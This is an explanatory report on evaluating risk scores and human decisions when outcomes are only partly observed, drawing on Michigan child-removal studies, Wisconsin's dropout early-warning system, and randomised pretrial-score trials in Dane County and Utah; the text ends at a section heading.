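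Comparing removal rates without accounting for risk can hide unequal treatment. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, report that investigators remove Black and white children at similar rates once the state has opened an investigation. If Black children at that stage are at lower risk, as in the Michigan estimates, similar removal rates imply unequal treatment of children at the same risk.

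Baron and colleagues combined the decisions of screeners and investigators to measure the racial gap in removals across the whole system. Calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in removal than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. The average removal rate for all calls was 2.0%, so the gap was 55% of the average.

A child has to pass through both screening and investigation to enter foster care, so the researchers could divide the racial gap in placements between the two stages. Screeners sent calls about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about equally risky white children. This accounts for little of the final gap because investigators remove only a few of the children who reach them. Screeners account for 12.5% of the gap if the calculation applies white children's removal rate to the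 extra investigations, and 18.6% if it applies Black children's rate. Investigators account for the rest.

The method also gives removal rates for children who would and would not have been re-investigated, using the same arithmetic as in the table for investigator B.

| Removal rate, all calls | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be re-investigated if left at home | 7.9% | 3.9% | 4.0 points |
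| Would not be re-investigated | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.5 points, not statistically significant |

In risk-tool terms, the system's recall was twice as high for Black children. The researchers suggest that the state may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. That conclusion needs evidence about the effects of foster care as well as about risk. The researchers cite earlier Michigan studies which found that removal improved schooling and reduced criminal convictions among children whose removal depended on which investigator they got. They acknowledge that Doyle's studies, which also used the assignment of investigators, found more harmful effects. If removal does more harm than good, the higher recall is a burden to Black children.

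### Is assignment really close to random?

The queue and the rotation are the best reasons to believe that cases are assigned to investigators effectively at random, but Baron and colleagues also checked the data. They measured each investigator's strictness from their other cases, then tested whether the facts of a case predicted the strictness of the investigator who received it. These facts included the child's age and sex, the type of allegation, the alleged perpetrator and the number of children involved. They strongly predicted whether the child was removed but did not reliably predict the investigator's strictness. If assignment were random, a relationship with strictness at least as strong as the one observed would appear about one time in six, both for Black children and for white children. In the equivalent test for screeners, the figure was about one in eight. White investigators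 were also no more likely than others to receive white children.

Each test covered tens of thousands of cases, so a large imbalance in these facts would have shown up. The tests can't detect an imbalance in facts that nobody recorded, which could arise if a supervisor gave the most frightening cases to a trusted investigator. If that investigator were also strict, the children left at home from that caseload would be at higher risk than if cases had been assigned evenly, and the line would be too flat.

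### Does an investigator matter only through removal?

The line also assumes that the number of children removed is the only difference between A and B that affects the risk at home. But B's visits might also frighten some parents into behaving better, cutting the maltreatment rate among the children B leaves at home by 1 percentage point. Without that effect, the rate would have been 15.2%, the line would reach 15.5% at zero removals, and 20% of the children B removed would have been in danger, instead of 44%.

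Baron and colleagues looked for such effects at both stages. They estimated that being investigated at all changes the re-investigation rate, which is about 13%, by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. This is only partly reassuring. Each limit has a standard error of 3 points, so the test could easily miss a substantial effect.

Other checks test how large an effect would have to be to overturn the racial gap. Investigators recommended services such as parenting classes, without removing the child, in 6.8% of cases. Take-up of one common programme was only 5% to 10%. If 10% of families took up the services, the gap among investigated children would be between 0.8 and 1.7 points, however much the services helped or harmed them. The gap could be zero only if take-up were around 60%.

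Investigators' visits might also change how families behave. For the gap to disappear, visits would have to lower the risk for Black children by about 5 points and raise it for white children by about 5 points. That seems very unlikely, so the gap is much more reliable than the estimate of how many removed children were in danger.

### How far the line has to reach

We can set limits on the maltreatment rate for the whole caseload without using a line. A removed 20 children whose outcomes at home are unknown. If none of them would have suffered maltreatment there, the rate is 15.1%, and if all of them would have, it is 17.1%. The same limits apply to B because B's cases are equivalent.

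| Assumption | Rate if nobody were removed | Share of B's removed children in danger |
|---|---|---|
| None of A's 20 was in danger | 15.1% | 29% |
| Straight line | 16.0% | 44% |
| All of A's 20 were in danger | 17.1% | 62% |

The straight line could put the maltreatment rate at zero removals too low. If lenient investigators remove only the children in the most obvious danger, the first few removals will lower the rate of maltreatment at home faster than later ones, and the true curve will be steeper near zero than the line.

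Michigan suits the method because many investigators and screeners there have removal rates close to zero, so the line only has to be extended a short way to reach zero. Baron and colleagues also fitted a curve and a line that gives more weight to investigators with removal rates near zero, and both gave almost the same estimate. New York's bail judges set cash bail or a similar condition for nearly 30% of defendants, so the line would have to be extended further there if many of those defendants stay in jail.

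The remaining uncertainty has little effect on the estimated racial gap in risk but can greatly change the estimated share of removed children who were in danger. Across the researchers' main specification and three alternatives, the estimated risk for investigated Black children ranged from 14.5% to 15.8%, while the racial gap stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The share of removed children who were in danger is calculated by dividing by the removal rate, so with a removal rate of 4.2%, a difference of 1.3 points in the estimated risk can change that share by about 30 points.

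It is also less certain that the gap is concentrated among children in danger than that the gap exists. Without extrapolation, the published limits on risk imply that investigators removed between 0% and 23% of the Black children who would have been re-investigated, and between 0% and 15% of such white children. Extrapolating the trend only to investigators who remove 1% of children narrows these ranges to roughly 8–14% and 4–9%. The ranges still overlap slightly, but most of the possible combinations have a higher rate for Black children.

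Many studies that use this kind of assignment also assume monotonicity, meaning that a strict decision-maker detains or removes everyone a lenient one would. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017), an earlier study of Miami and Philadelphia, relied on it. The assumption is strong because A might worry most about drug use and B about bruises, so each might remove some children the other would leave at home. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows that even a weaker version fails when judges can read the signs of risk and of safety equally well and hold no strong presumption either way. The extrapolation requires only that the average relationship between removal rates and maltreatment rates continue down to a removal rate of zero, so it doesn't need monotonicity.

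### Scoring a tool with the same method

The Michigan study judged people, but its method can also measure a risk tool's accuracy if a separate line is fitted for the children the tool flags. Suppose a tool that nobody has acted on flags 100 of the 1,000 children in each caseload. A removes 10 of them, and 48% of the 90 left at home suffer maltreatment. B removes 30, and 44% of the 70 left at home do. Extending the line to zero removals gives 50%, which is the tool's counterfactual precision. Its counterfactual recall is 31%, because it flags 50 of the 160 children who would suffer maltreatment if none were removed. An auditor who counted each removal as a false alarm would put the same tool's precision at 43% in A's caseload and 31% in B's.

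The method is also weakest for the flagged children. Even A removed 10% of them, compared with 2% of all children, so the line must be extended five times as far to reach a removal rate of zero. As with Allegheny's defaults, strictly enforcing the tool's recommendations would destroy the evidence, because A and B would then remove the same children.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used a version of this approach to test a bail algorithm for discrimination. They show that the test requires two quantities for each race, the average risk and how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow defendants' risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overrule an algorithm, again with outcomes missing for detained defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm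 when they overruled it.

An agency could divide the children further, by age or type of allegation, to get rates for narrower groups, but each group would need its own line and enough cases per investigator to fit it. Estimating the average risk for each race to within about half a percentage point took about 245,000 investigations in Michigan.

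## Wisconsin's dropout warnings: comparing students on either side of a threshold

The Michigan method relies on decision-makers who treat similar cases differently, and a fixed cut-off removes those differences. Until 2023 Wisconsin used a cut-off to warn schools about students who might not finish high school on time. Researchers estimated the effect of the warnings by comparing students just on either side of the cut-off.

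### A score from 0 to 100

About 6,000 students drop out of Wisconsin's public schools each year, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Most leave in the last two years of high school, but warning signs usually appear in the middle grades. The department launched DEWS in 2012 to find students at risk early.

The system estimated each student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant a high risk. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes scores for everyone in grades 6 to 9. The department released preliminary scores for grades 7 to 9 at the start of the school year and replaced them with final scores once the previous year's records were complete. The models used more than 40 variables, including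 attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results, race, gender and family income. Each year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results.

School staff who logged in saw the score, its margin of error and a risk category. A student was high-risk if the score plus the margin of error was below 78.5, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5. Everyone else was moderate-risk. The margin was about 3 points for nearly all students, so a score of 75 meant high risk and 76 meant moderate risk. About 11% of students were high-risk each year and 6% were moderate-risk.

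The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the categories to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department advised schools to start with the high-risk group but didn't require them to, and schools could set their own cut-offs.

### Why weighting fails here

In this section, the intervention is the high-risk label, and Y0 is 1 for a student who would fail to graduate on time if given the moderate label instead.

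The weighting used in Allegheny requires overlap, which Wisconsin lacks because every student below the cut-off gets the label. Their probability of being labelled, π, is 1, so the weight, 1 / (1 − π), is undefined, and there are no unlabelled students below the cut-off to apply it to. Predicting the outcome directly doesn't solve the problem either. A model trained on moderate-risk students would have to extrapolate to how students with much lower scores would do without the label, and no data could show whether its predictions were right.

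Comparing the two categories directly would be a worse way to estimate the label's effect, because high-risk students were less likely to graduate to begin with. Fewer than 70% of them graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk students, but that gap of more than 13 percentage points can't all be attributed to the label.

### Finding the jump

Regression discontinuity compares only the students closest to the cut-off. A student 0.1 points below it has almost the same record as a student 0.1 points above it, but only one of them gets the label. In this invented example, the graduation rate rises by 2 percentage points for each extra point.

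| Distance from the cut-off | Label | Graduate on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 points below | High risk | 79% |
| 1 to 2 points below | High risk | 81% |
| 0 to 1 point below | High risk | 83% |
| 0 to 1 point above | Moderate risk | 81% |
| 1 to 2 points above | Moderate risk | 83% |
| 2 to 3 points above | Moderate risk | 85% |

The labelled students graduate less often on average (81% against 83%), although the label helps them. To measure how much it helps:

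1. Draw a line through the three rates for labelled students and extend it up to the cut-off, where it reaches 84%.
2. Draw a line through the three rates for the others and extend it down to the cut-off, where it reaches 80%.
3. Subtract. Students at the cut-off graduate 4 points more often with the label than without it.

Analysts usually do all of this in one equation:

graduation rate = a + e × L + b × d + k × L × d

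Here d is the distance from the cut-off, negative for students below it, and L is 1 for students with the label and 0 for the rest. The effect of the label is e. The two lines can have different slopes, and k is the difference between the slopes. In the example, a is 80, e is 4, b is 2 and k is 0.

Each line has to extend only to the cut-off, where there are students on both sides, whereas the Michigan researchers had to extend their line to a removal rate that few investigators had. The method assumes that graduation rates would rise smoothly through the cut-off if no student had a label. That assumption would fail if another programme started at the same score, or if teachers could move favourite students across the cut-off.

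### The evaluation

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covers about 215,000 students from the four cohorts that received scores in eighth grade, from 2013–14 onwards, and whose graduation results were known by 2021.

The scores ranked students well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time. Based on each category's size and graduation rate, the high-risk label had a precision of about 30% and a recall of about 48%.

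The scores were poorly calibrated, as students graduated much more often than predicted. Successful warnings could also produce this pattern, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large. About 80% of White students with a score of about 35 graduated, a difference of 45 points, and the label's estimated effect was far smaller, at least near the cut-off.

The scores were closer to actual graduation rates for non-White students. Non-White students who graduated at a rate of 80% had scores of about 60, so a school that worked up from the lowest score would have reached White students before non-White students at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues found similar patterns for students with disabilities and those from low-income families.

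To measure the label's effect, the researchers compared students within 1 point on either side of the cut-off, in districts that logged in at least once a year. They found no sign that scores bunched on one side, and students on the two sides were similar in attendance, race, income and disability.

| Comparison | Students | Change in graduation rate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
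|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk label instead of moderate | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Same, girls only | 782 | −0.1 | −10 to +10 |
| Same, non-White students only | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7 to +10.7 |
| Same, free or reduced-price lunch only | 1,476 | +2.8 | −5 to +10.6 |
| Moderate-risk label instead of low | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the interval includes zero, so the researchers can't rule out that the label had no effect. They also can't tell whether it helped some groups more than others.

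Perdomo and colleagues' estimate falls by half, to 2.4 points, when they include every student within 2 points of the cut-off. They regard the result as insensitive to how many students they include, which is true of their conclusion but less true of the estimate. A wider window adds students and narrows the margin of error, but it also relies more on the lines being straight.

The researchers also tried a test that does need overlap. Because the department retrained its models every year, two students with identical records could get different scores in different years. If scores affected graduation, a model given a student's score and record should predict graduation better than one given only the record. The AUROC was 0.863 with the score and 0.862 without it. This is weak evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, the scores may not have varied enough from year to year for the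 test to work.

### Accurate and perhaps useless

If the label had little effect, students who received it would have done about as well without it, so the tool's measured accuracy is close to its counterfactual accuracy. The formula from Ansari and colleagues used earlier shows how close the two are. It adds the events prevented per flagged person to measured precision. The table assumes that the label had the same effect on every high-risk student.

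| Effect of the label on graduation | Counterfactual precision | Counterfactual recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | 28% | 47% |
| None | 30% | 48% |
| 4.8 points higher | 35% | 52% |
| 11.6 points higher | 42% | 57% |

The measured accuracy of DEWS is therefore probably about right. A state could publish these figures every year, with good reason to believe them, even if the system didn't help any additional students graduate.

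The evaluation doesn't show why the label might have failed. Counsellors may already have known which students were struggling, or may have had nothing useful to offer them. García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* reports that The Markup's investigation found staff lacked proper training in what the labels meant and how to respond. The investigation also found that some students thought the labels were stigmatising, which could make the effect negative for some of them.

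### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate applies to students close to the cut-off, who had roughly an 80% chance of graduating. A student with a score of 30 might benefit far more from a warning, or might not be helped by anything a counsellor can arrange. Regression discontinuity can't be used to estimate the effect at that score, because no moderate-risk students score that low to serve as a comparison.

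It also measures the effect of a label and not of help. Suppose a label raises the share of students who get tutoring from 20% to 50%, and graduation jumps by 5 points. If the label works only through tutoring, the effect of tutoring on the students who got it because of the label is:

jump in graduation / jump in share helped = 5 / 0.3 ≈ 17 points

Tutoring would then be very effective, and the main problem would be getting it to students. If the label raised the share of students tutored only from 20% to 22%, even a good programme would barely change graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues measured the jump in graduation rates but not the jump in the share of students tutored, so a disappointing result for the label doesn't show that tutoring is ineffective.

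Moderate-risk students, the comparison group, were next in priority for attention after high-risk students, and some may have had a high-risk label in an earlier grade. Any school that set its own cut-off would also have reduced the jump at the state's cut-off.

The findings justify doubting DEWS, but they don't show that it failed, because the study could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. With a margin of error of nearly 7 points, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was close to 10 points. To detect a 5-point effect as reliably, it would have needed about 7,000 students within 1 point of the cut-off, or about 15 years of cohorts. Yet with about 65,000 students in each grade, a 5-point effect would mean about 350 more graduates a year if it applied to all students labelled high-risk.

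### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as class size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students.

Of the 11% of students the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% rated most at risk by the school-and-district model. Adding data about individual students raised the AUROC by 0.08. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that students in the same school tend to have similar predictions even when their own records differ. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all students who leave without a diploma.

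The researchers argue that the gap between 61% and 68% doesn't matter. If an intervention raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate, helping 110 of every 1,000 students produces 5.5 more graduates whichever model chooses them. The students the school-and-district model chose also had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

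That argument assumes the 5-point effect is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that help enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so. The full model's 110 students include 43 who would not graduate without help, and the other model's include 35, so helping the full model's students would produce about 5.4 extra graduates, compared with about 4.4 for the other's. Across the state, that is a difference of around 60 graduates a year. The regression discontinuity can't show which assumption is right, because it measures the effect at only one level of risk.

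Scoring districts also misses struggling students in successful districts. One in ten students in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not on the district-based model's high-risk list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend schools whose staff have more time for them. They also point out that school-level scores can direct money to smaller classes and better buildings, which a list of individual students cannot do. They caution against applying the finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

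There is also a legal argument for school-level data. García Mathewson reports that Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says a government body may use race only in a way "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is such an interest, but it is a poor defence for using race if the label doesn't prevent any dropouts.

### The state withdraws the scores

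In September 2023 a spokesperson for the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that the department had heard concerns for some time and was considering changes. The department then wrote to school districts that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system on college readiness, and it removed the scores on 12 October 2023. It said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention the evaluation. On its DEWS web page, the department says it is evaluating the system's future and that schools should use local data in the meantime.

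In *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026), the department reported that the state's graduation rate rose for a fourth year in 2024–25, reaching a record. This isn't evidence in favour of removing the DEWS scores, because the class of 2025 started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still see them. The students who were starting ninth grade when the scores disappeared are due to graduate in 2027.

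### Warning systems elsewhere

Another regression discontinuity study, by Yusuf Canbolat, examined a large school district in the Southeast whose system flags students by how many days they miss. According to the Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, the district, Pasco County, labelled students "at risk" after seven absences and "off track" after 18. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief on the study, reports that the system cut chronic absence among better-off students by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, but had no significant effect on poorer students. Canbolat told Education Week (2024) that the causes of poorer students' absences, such as jobs, caring for siblings and unstable housing, are harder to influence.

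Randomised trials are not limited to students near a cut-off. In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 first- and second-year students, to adopt an early-warning programme or wait a year.

| After one year | Programme schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% |
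| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average | 17% | 19%, not a significant difference |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

The first two differences are encouraging, especially since most schools followed few of the programme's steps. But the trial ended before any students could graduate, and nobody knows whether reducing absence or course failure in this way leads to more diplomas. Programme schools also offered no more interventions than the others, so it is unclear what caused the improvement.

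In *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026) found that students scored by the state's system were 3 percentage points more likely to graduate than comparable students who weren't scored. Scoring wasn't randomly assigned. Schools chose whether to use the system and sometimes which students to score, so the researchers don't treat the difference as the system's effect. In a small survey, 39% of schools that used the system said they didn't use any data when intervening with students.

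*Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout Prevention Experiment* (Dee, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a comprehensive support programme for 2,528 students in two poor urban districts. The effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant, though it varied between sites and over time. If an established programme of intensive support does little to raise graduation rates, a label that only prompts a counsellor to consider offering support is unlikely to do much better.

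## Pretrial release in Wisconsin and Utah: randomising the score instead of the decision

The study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings measured how a label affected students near a cut-off. Courts in Wisconsin and Utah ran a more direct test by choosing at random which cases came with a risk score. A judge still decided every case, so no one was jailed or released at random. Trials like these show how much a score changes the number of wrong decisions, even though the total number cannot be known.

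### What the score predicts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a set of scores meant to inform that decision. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development. The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. Two scores rate the risks of missing a court date and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and a flag marks a raised risk of a violent offence. Each area has its own rules for turning these into a recommendation, such as release on a promise to return or cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to leave jail.

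The intervention here is cash bail, and the scores estimate Y0, the outcome if the court releases the person without it. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Kentucky, Utah and New Jersey use the PSA statewide.

Courts often check the scores against the records of people they released. Policy Research Associates did this in Pennington County, South Dakota, and found that the PSA was fair at predicting new arrests and poor at predicting missed court dates. This check has the selective labels problem because it leaves out everyone the judges held.

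### Two trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran its trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff calculated a PSA score for each one but gave the court commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. The commissioner then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it a close call and followed the PSA, which favoured a signature bond.

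Utah's courts adopted the PSA on 29 May 2018, although a legislative committee had urged them to halt the change. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way* (2018) reports that the bail bond industry also objected, since fewer people would likely have to pay for their release. The Utah trial covered four counties and randomised by defendant, so judges saw the score in all of a defendant's cases or in none. Utah judges make the first release decision from a file, without a hearing.

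The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption is safe in Utah, where defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score. It is less certain in Dane County, where lawyers on both sides also received the printout and a commissioner might mention the score aloud, though hearing about a score probably does little to change what someone does months later.

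Judges might also apply what they learn from the cases with scores to the cases without them. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the score's effect.

### Why the difference is known and the level is not

Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without the score and 1,000 with it, and either release or detain each person.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
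| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 590 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Judges can make two kinds of error. They make a missed arrest when they release someone who is then arrested again, and that arrest appears in the records. They make a needless detention when they detain someone who would not have been arrested again if released, an error nobody can observe.

A lottery determined which cases came with a score, so, apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number, M, of people who would be arrested again if released.

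| | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detentions | M − 140 | M − 130 | +10 |
| Needless detentions | 440 − M | 410 − M | −30 |
| All errors | 580 − M | 540 − M | −40 |

The 440 is the 1,000 people minus the 560 whom judges released without a new arrest, and the 410 is calculated the same way. M cancels in the last column, so the score prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases whatever M is. The fall of 10 in arrests among released people is also the rise in correct detentions, because everyone with Y0 = 1 is either released or detained.

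The same trial result could come from courts where M is anywhere from 140 to 410. M is at least 140 because the judges without the score released 140 people who were arrested again. It is at most 410 because the judges with the score released 590 people who were not.

| | If M is 140 | If M is 410 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the score | 440 | 170 |
| Errors with the score | 400 | 130 |
| Correct detentions without the score | 0 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
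| Correct detentions with the score | 10 of 280 | 280 of 280 |

Nearly every detention is needless in the first court and correct in the second, but the trial's results can't distinguish the two courts. The trial compares two ways of making decisions, much as the Michigan study compared strict and lenient investigators, but it doesn't need a straight line because it estimates only the difference between the two ways.

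A needless detention and a missed arrest may not be equally bad. If a needless detention is ℓ times as bad as a missed arrest, then:

change in cost = change in missed arrests − ℓ × change in people released without a new arrest

In the example this is −10 − 30ℓ, so the score helps whatever ℓ is. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that analysts can calculate this from the release rate and the rate of missed arrests, which many evaluators already track. D'Amour also wants evaluators to set ℓ openly, because the two kinds of error can harm different people. In bail decisions, a missed arrest harms the public and a needless detention harms the defendant.

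### Small changes in Dane County

The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only the first arrest of each.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

Missed arrests fell by about 11 per 1,000 cases and needless cash bail by about 7, so errors fell by 1.7 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the score may have made no difference. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for the facts of each case and also found no significant change, overall or by race or gender. Between 22% and 47% of defendants would have been arrested again if released on a signature bond.

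Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the score affected men and women differently. The share of women who received a signature bond was 79% without the score and 84% with it, while for men it was 74% and 72%.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which found that 28% of people were arrested again in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either. Judges had paid some attention to the score. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't.

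Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the PSA was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. That comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it may understate the score's accuracy if judges kept the riskiest high scorers in jail.

Cash bail also seems to change few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The trial didn't randomise bail, so the estimate depends on further assumptions. If it is roughly right, and at least 22% of defendants would be arrested again on a signature bond, cash bail makes no difference to about three-quarters or more of the people for whom the method counts it as the correct decision.

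According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county planned to end the randomisation on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report, and to print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from then on.

### What if the score had decided?

Judges in Dane County made every decision, but staff calculated the score for every case, so researchers can ask what would have happened if judges had always followed its recommendation. In the 943 cases without a printout, the score recommended cash bail for 36% of people and judges imposed it on 25%. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the records show who had a new arrest. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail where the score recommended a signature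 bond, so the records don't show whether the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond (Y0).

Each of those 89 people can shift the difference in errors between the judge and the recommendation by two. If the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, the judge was right and the recommendation was wrong; otherwise the reverse is true. The difference could therefore lie anywhere in a range of 178 errors, or 19 percentage points. The other half of the trial narrows the range, because judges who saw the score imposed cash bail against its recommendation less often.

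Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than judges imposed, with no significant difference in missed arrests. Judges do better overall if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that ratio the comparison is inconclusive, and the data don't show the score doing better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. In the preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report that judges do better on violent arrests at ratios as low as 0.35.

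These ratios imply that, for a person whose chance of a new arrest is p, cash bail reduces the expected loss from errors when p is greater than ℓ / (1 + ℓ). That threshold is 64% for a ratio of 1.78 and 26% for 0.35. Violent arrests are rare, so a rule that imposes more bail will nearly always look worse when violent arrest is the outcome. The finding also partly reflects the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations, since Dane County could have recommended bail less often without changing the scores.

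The same method can test any rule that researchers can apply to old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to choose between bail and release using the same facts as the PSA, and it would also have imposed more needless bail than the judges did. Llama 3 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Utah's judges were harsher than the score

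The Utah results are preliminary, and sources differ on the sample size. The slides for a January 2026 talk, *Triage Score* (Imai, 2026), give it as 7,000 arrests, but their tables add up to 8,986. The full paper from June, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), reports 9,855 first arrests, and the counts in its table fit that figure.

Judges in Utah released few people without cash bail, although the recommendation was release in about two-thirds of cases. These figures per 1,000 cases come from the percentages in the June paper.

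| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 183 | 236 |
| Of these, new arrest within two years | 22 | 30 |
| Of these, no new arrest | 161 | 206 |

By the same derivation, the score added about 8 missed arrests and removed about 45 needless bail decisions. It therefore improved decisions unless a missed arrest is more than about five times as bad as a needless cash bail. This conclusion requires only that the score was assigned at random and affected arrests solely through the judge's decision.

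In Dane County the recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions, and in Utah they were more lenient. In both, judges agreed with the recommendation more often when they saw it. A score's effect on errors therefore depends on what judges would do without it, and we can't conclude from a trial in one court that it will help in another.

### Scoring people by what bail would change

The people at highest risk aren't always the ones an intervention helps most, so Imai and colleagues propose a triage score, which estimates a person's chance of belonging to each of the four hidden groups: safe, preventable, harmed by the intervention and affected either way. A court would assign a loss to each decision in each group and choose the decision with the lower expected loss. A risk score doesn't distinguish preventable people from those affected either way, because both have Y0 = 1.

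In general, nobody can calculate how well such a rule performs, because that requires knowing the size of each group. Suppose a court imposes bail on 100 people, of whom 60 would have a new arrest if released and 30 have one with bail. Very different mixtures of people fit those totals, as in the first section's example. Suppose also that the loss is 0.1 for each person given bail and 1 for each new arrest, plus a regret loss of 0.2 for each person who would have had no new arrest if released.

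| | Bail never causes an arrest | Bail causes as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 30 | 60 |
| Harmed by bail | 0 | 30 |
| Affected either way | 30 | 0 |
| Safe | 40 | 10 |
| Total cost | 48 | 48 |
| Total cost, plus 0.5 for each person harmed | 48 | 63 |

The first total is the same for both mixtures because it adds separate costs for what happened with bail (30 arrests) and what would have happened without it (40 people with no arrest). Such costs are called additive. The extra cost for harm depends on both outcomes for the same person, so including it makes the total change with the mixture.

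Imai and colleagues draw on a proof by Koch and Imai that, assuming bail decisions are unconfounded, researchers can identify the expected cost only if the costs are additive. With additive costs, a court can't penalise causing an arrest more than failing to prevent one, beyond the separate costs of the bail and the arrest. When the only choice is bail or release, an ordinary cost can always replace the regret cost. The regret cost can make a difference when judges have more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

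The condition about confounding is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because the researchers obtained the files that judges used, including the arresting officer's written account. They used an open language model to convert these accounts into numbers they could adjust for. Those numbers still had to capture whatever in each account influenced the judge, because the trial randomised the score and not the bail decision.

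In the Utah data, whether judges did better with the score depended on the loss values the researchers chose. The higher the loss they assigned to cash bail, the more the results favoured the score. Taking account of the outcome with bail often made the comparison more ambiguous. The June paper sets out a way to evaluate decisions but does not build a triage score that a court could use. Imai's slides mention a planned trial of such a score.

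### Arrests and missed hearings as outcomes

The derivation counts arrests correctly, but the police decide whom to arrest. Like the official findings of maltreatment in New Zealand, arrests partly reflect whom officials watch most closely. Randomising the score doesn't fix this, because both halves of the trial use the same records.

The PSA's inputs come from criminal records, so heavy policing can raise both a person's score and the chance that the outcome will seem to confirm it. This is a concern in Dane County. Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that Black residents made up 5% of the county's population but 44% of referrals to its pretrial services from 2018 to 2020. Black and Native American residents were also arrested at disproportionately high rates.

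A missed court date is also an imperfect measure of whether someone is avoiding justice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025* describes researchers who distinguish deliberate absence from problems with transport or childcare. A judge may be right that a person without a car would miss court, but a lift to the hearing would be a better response than bail.

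### Detention has costs even when the prediction is right

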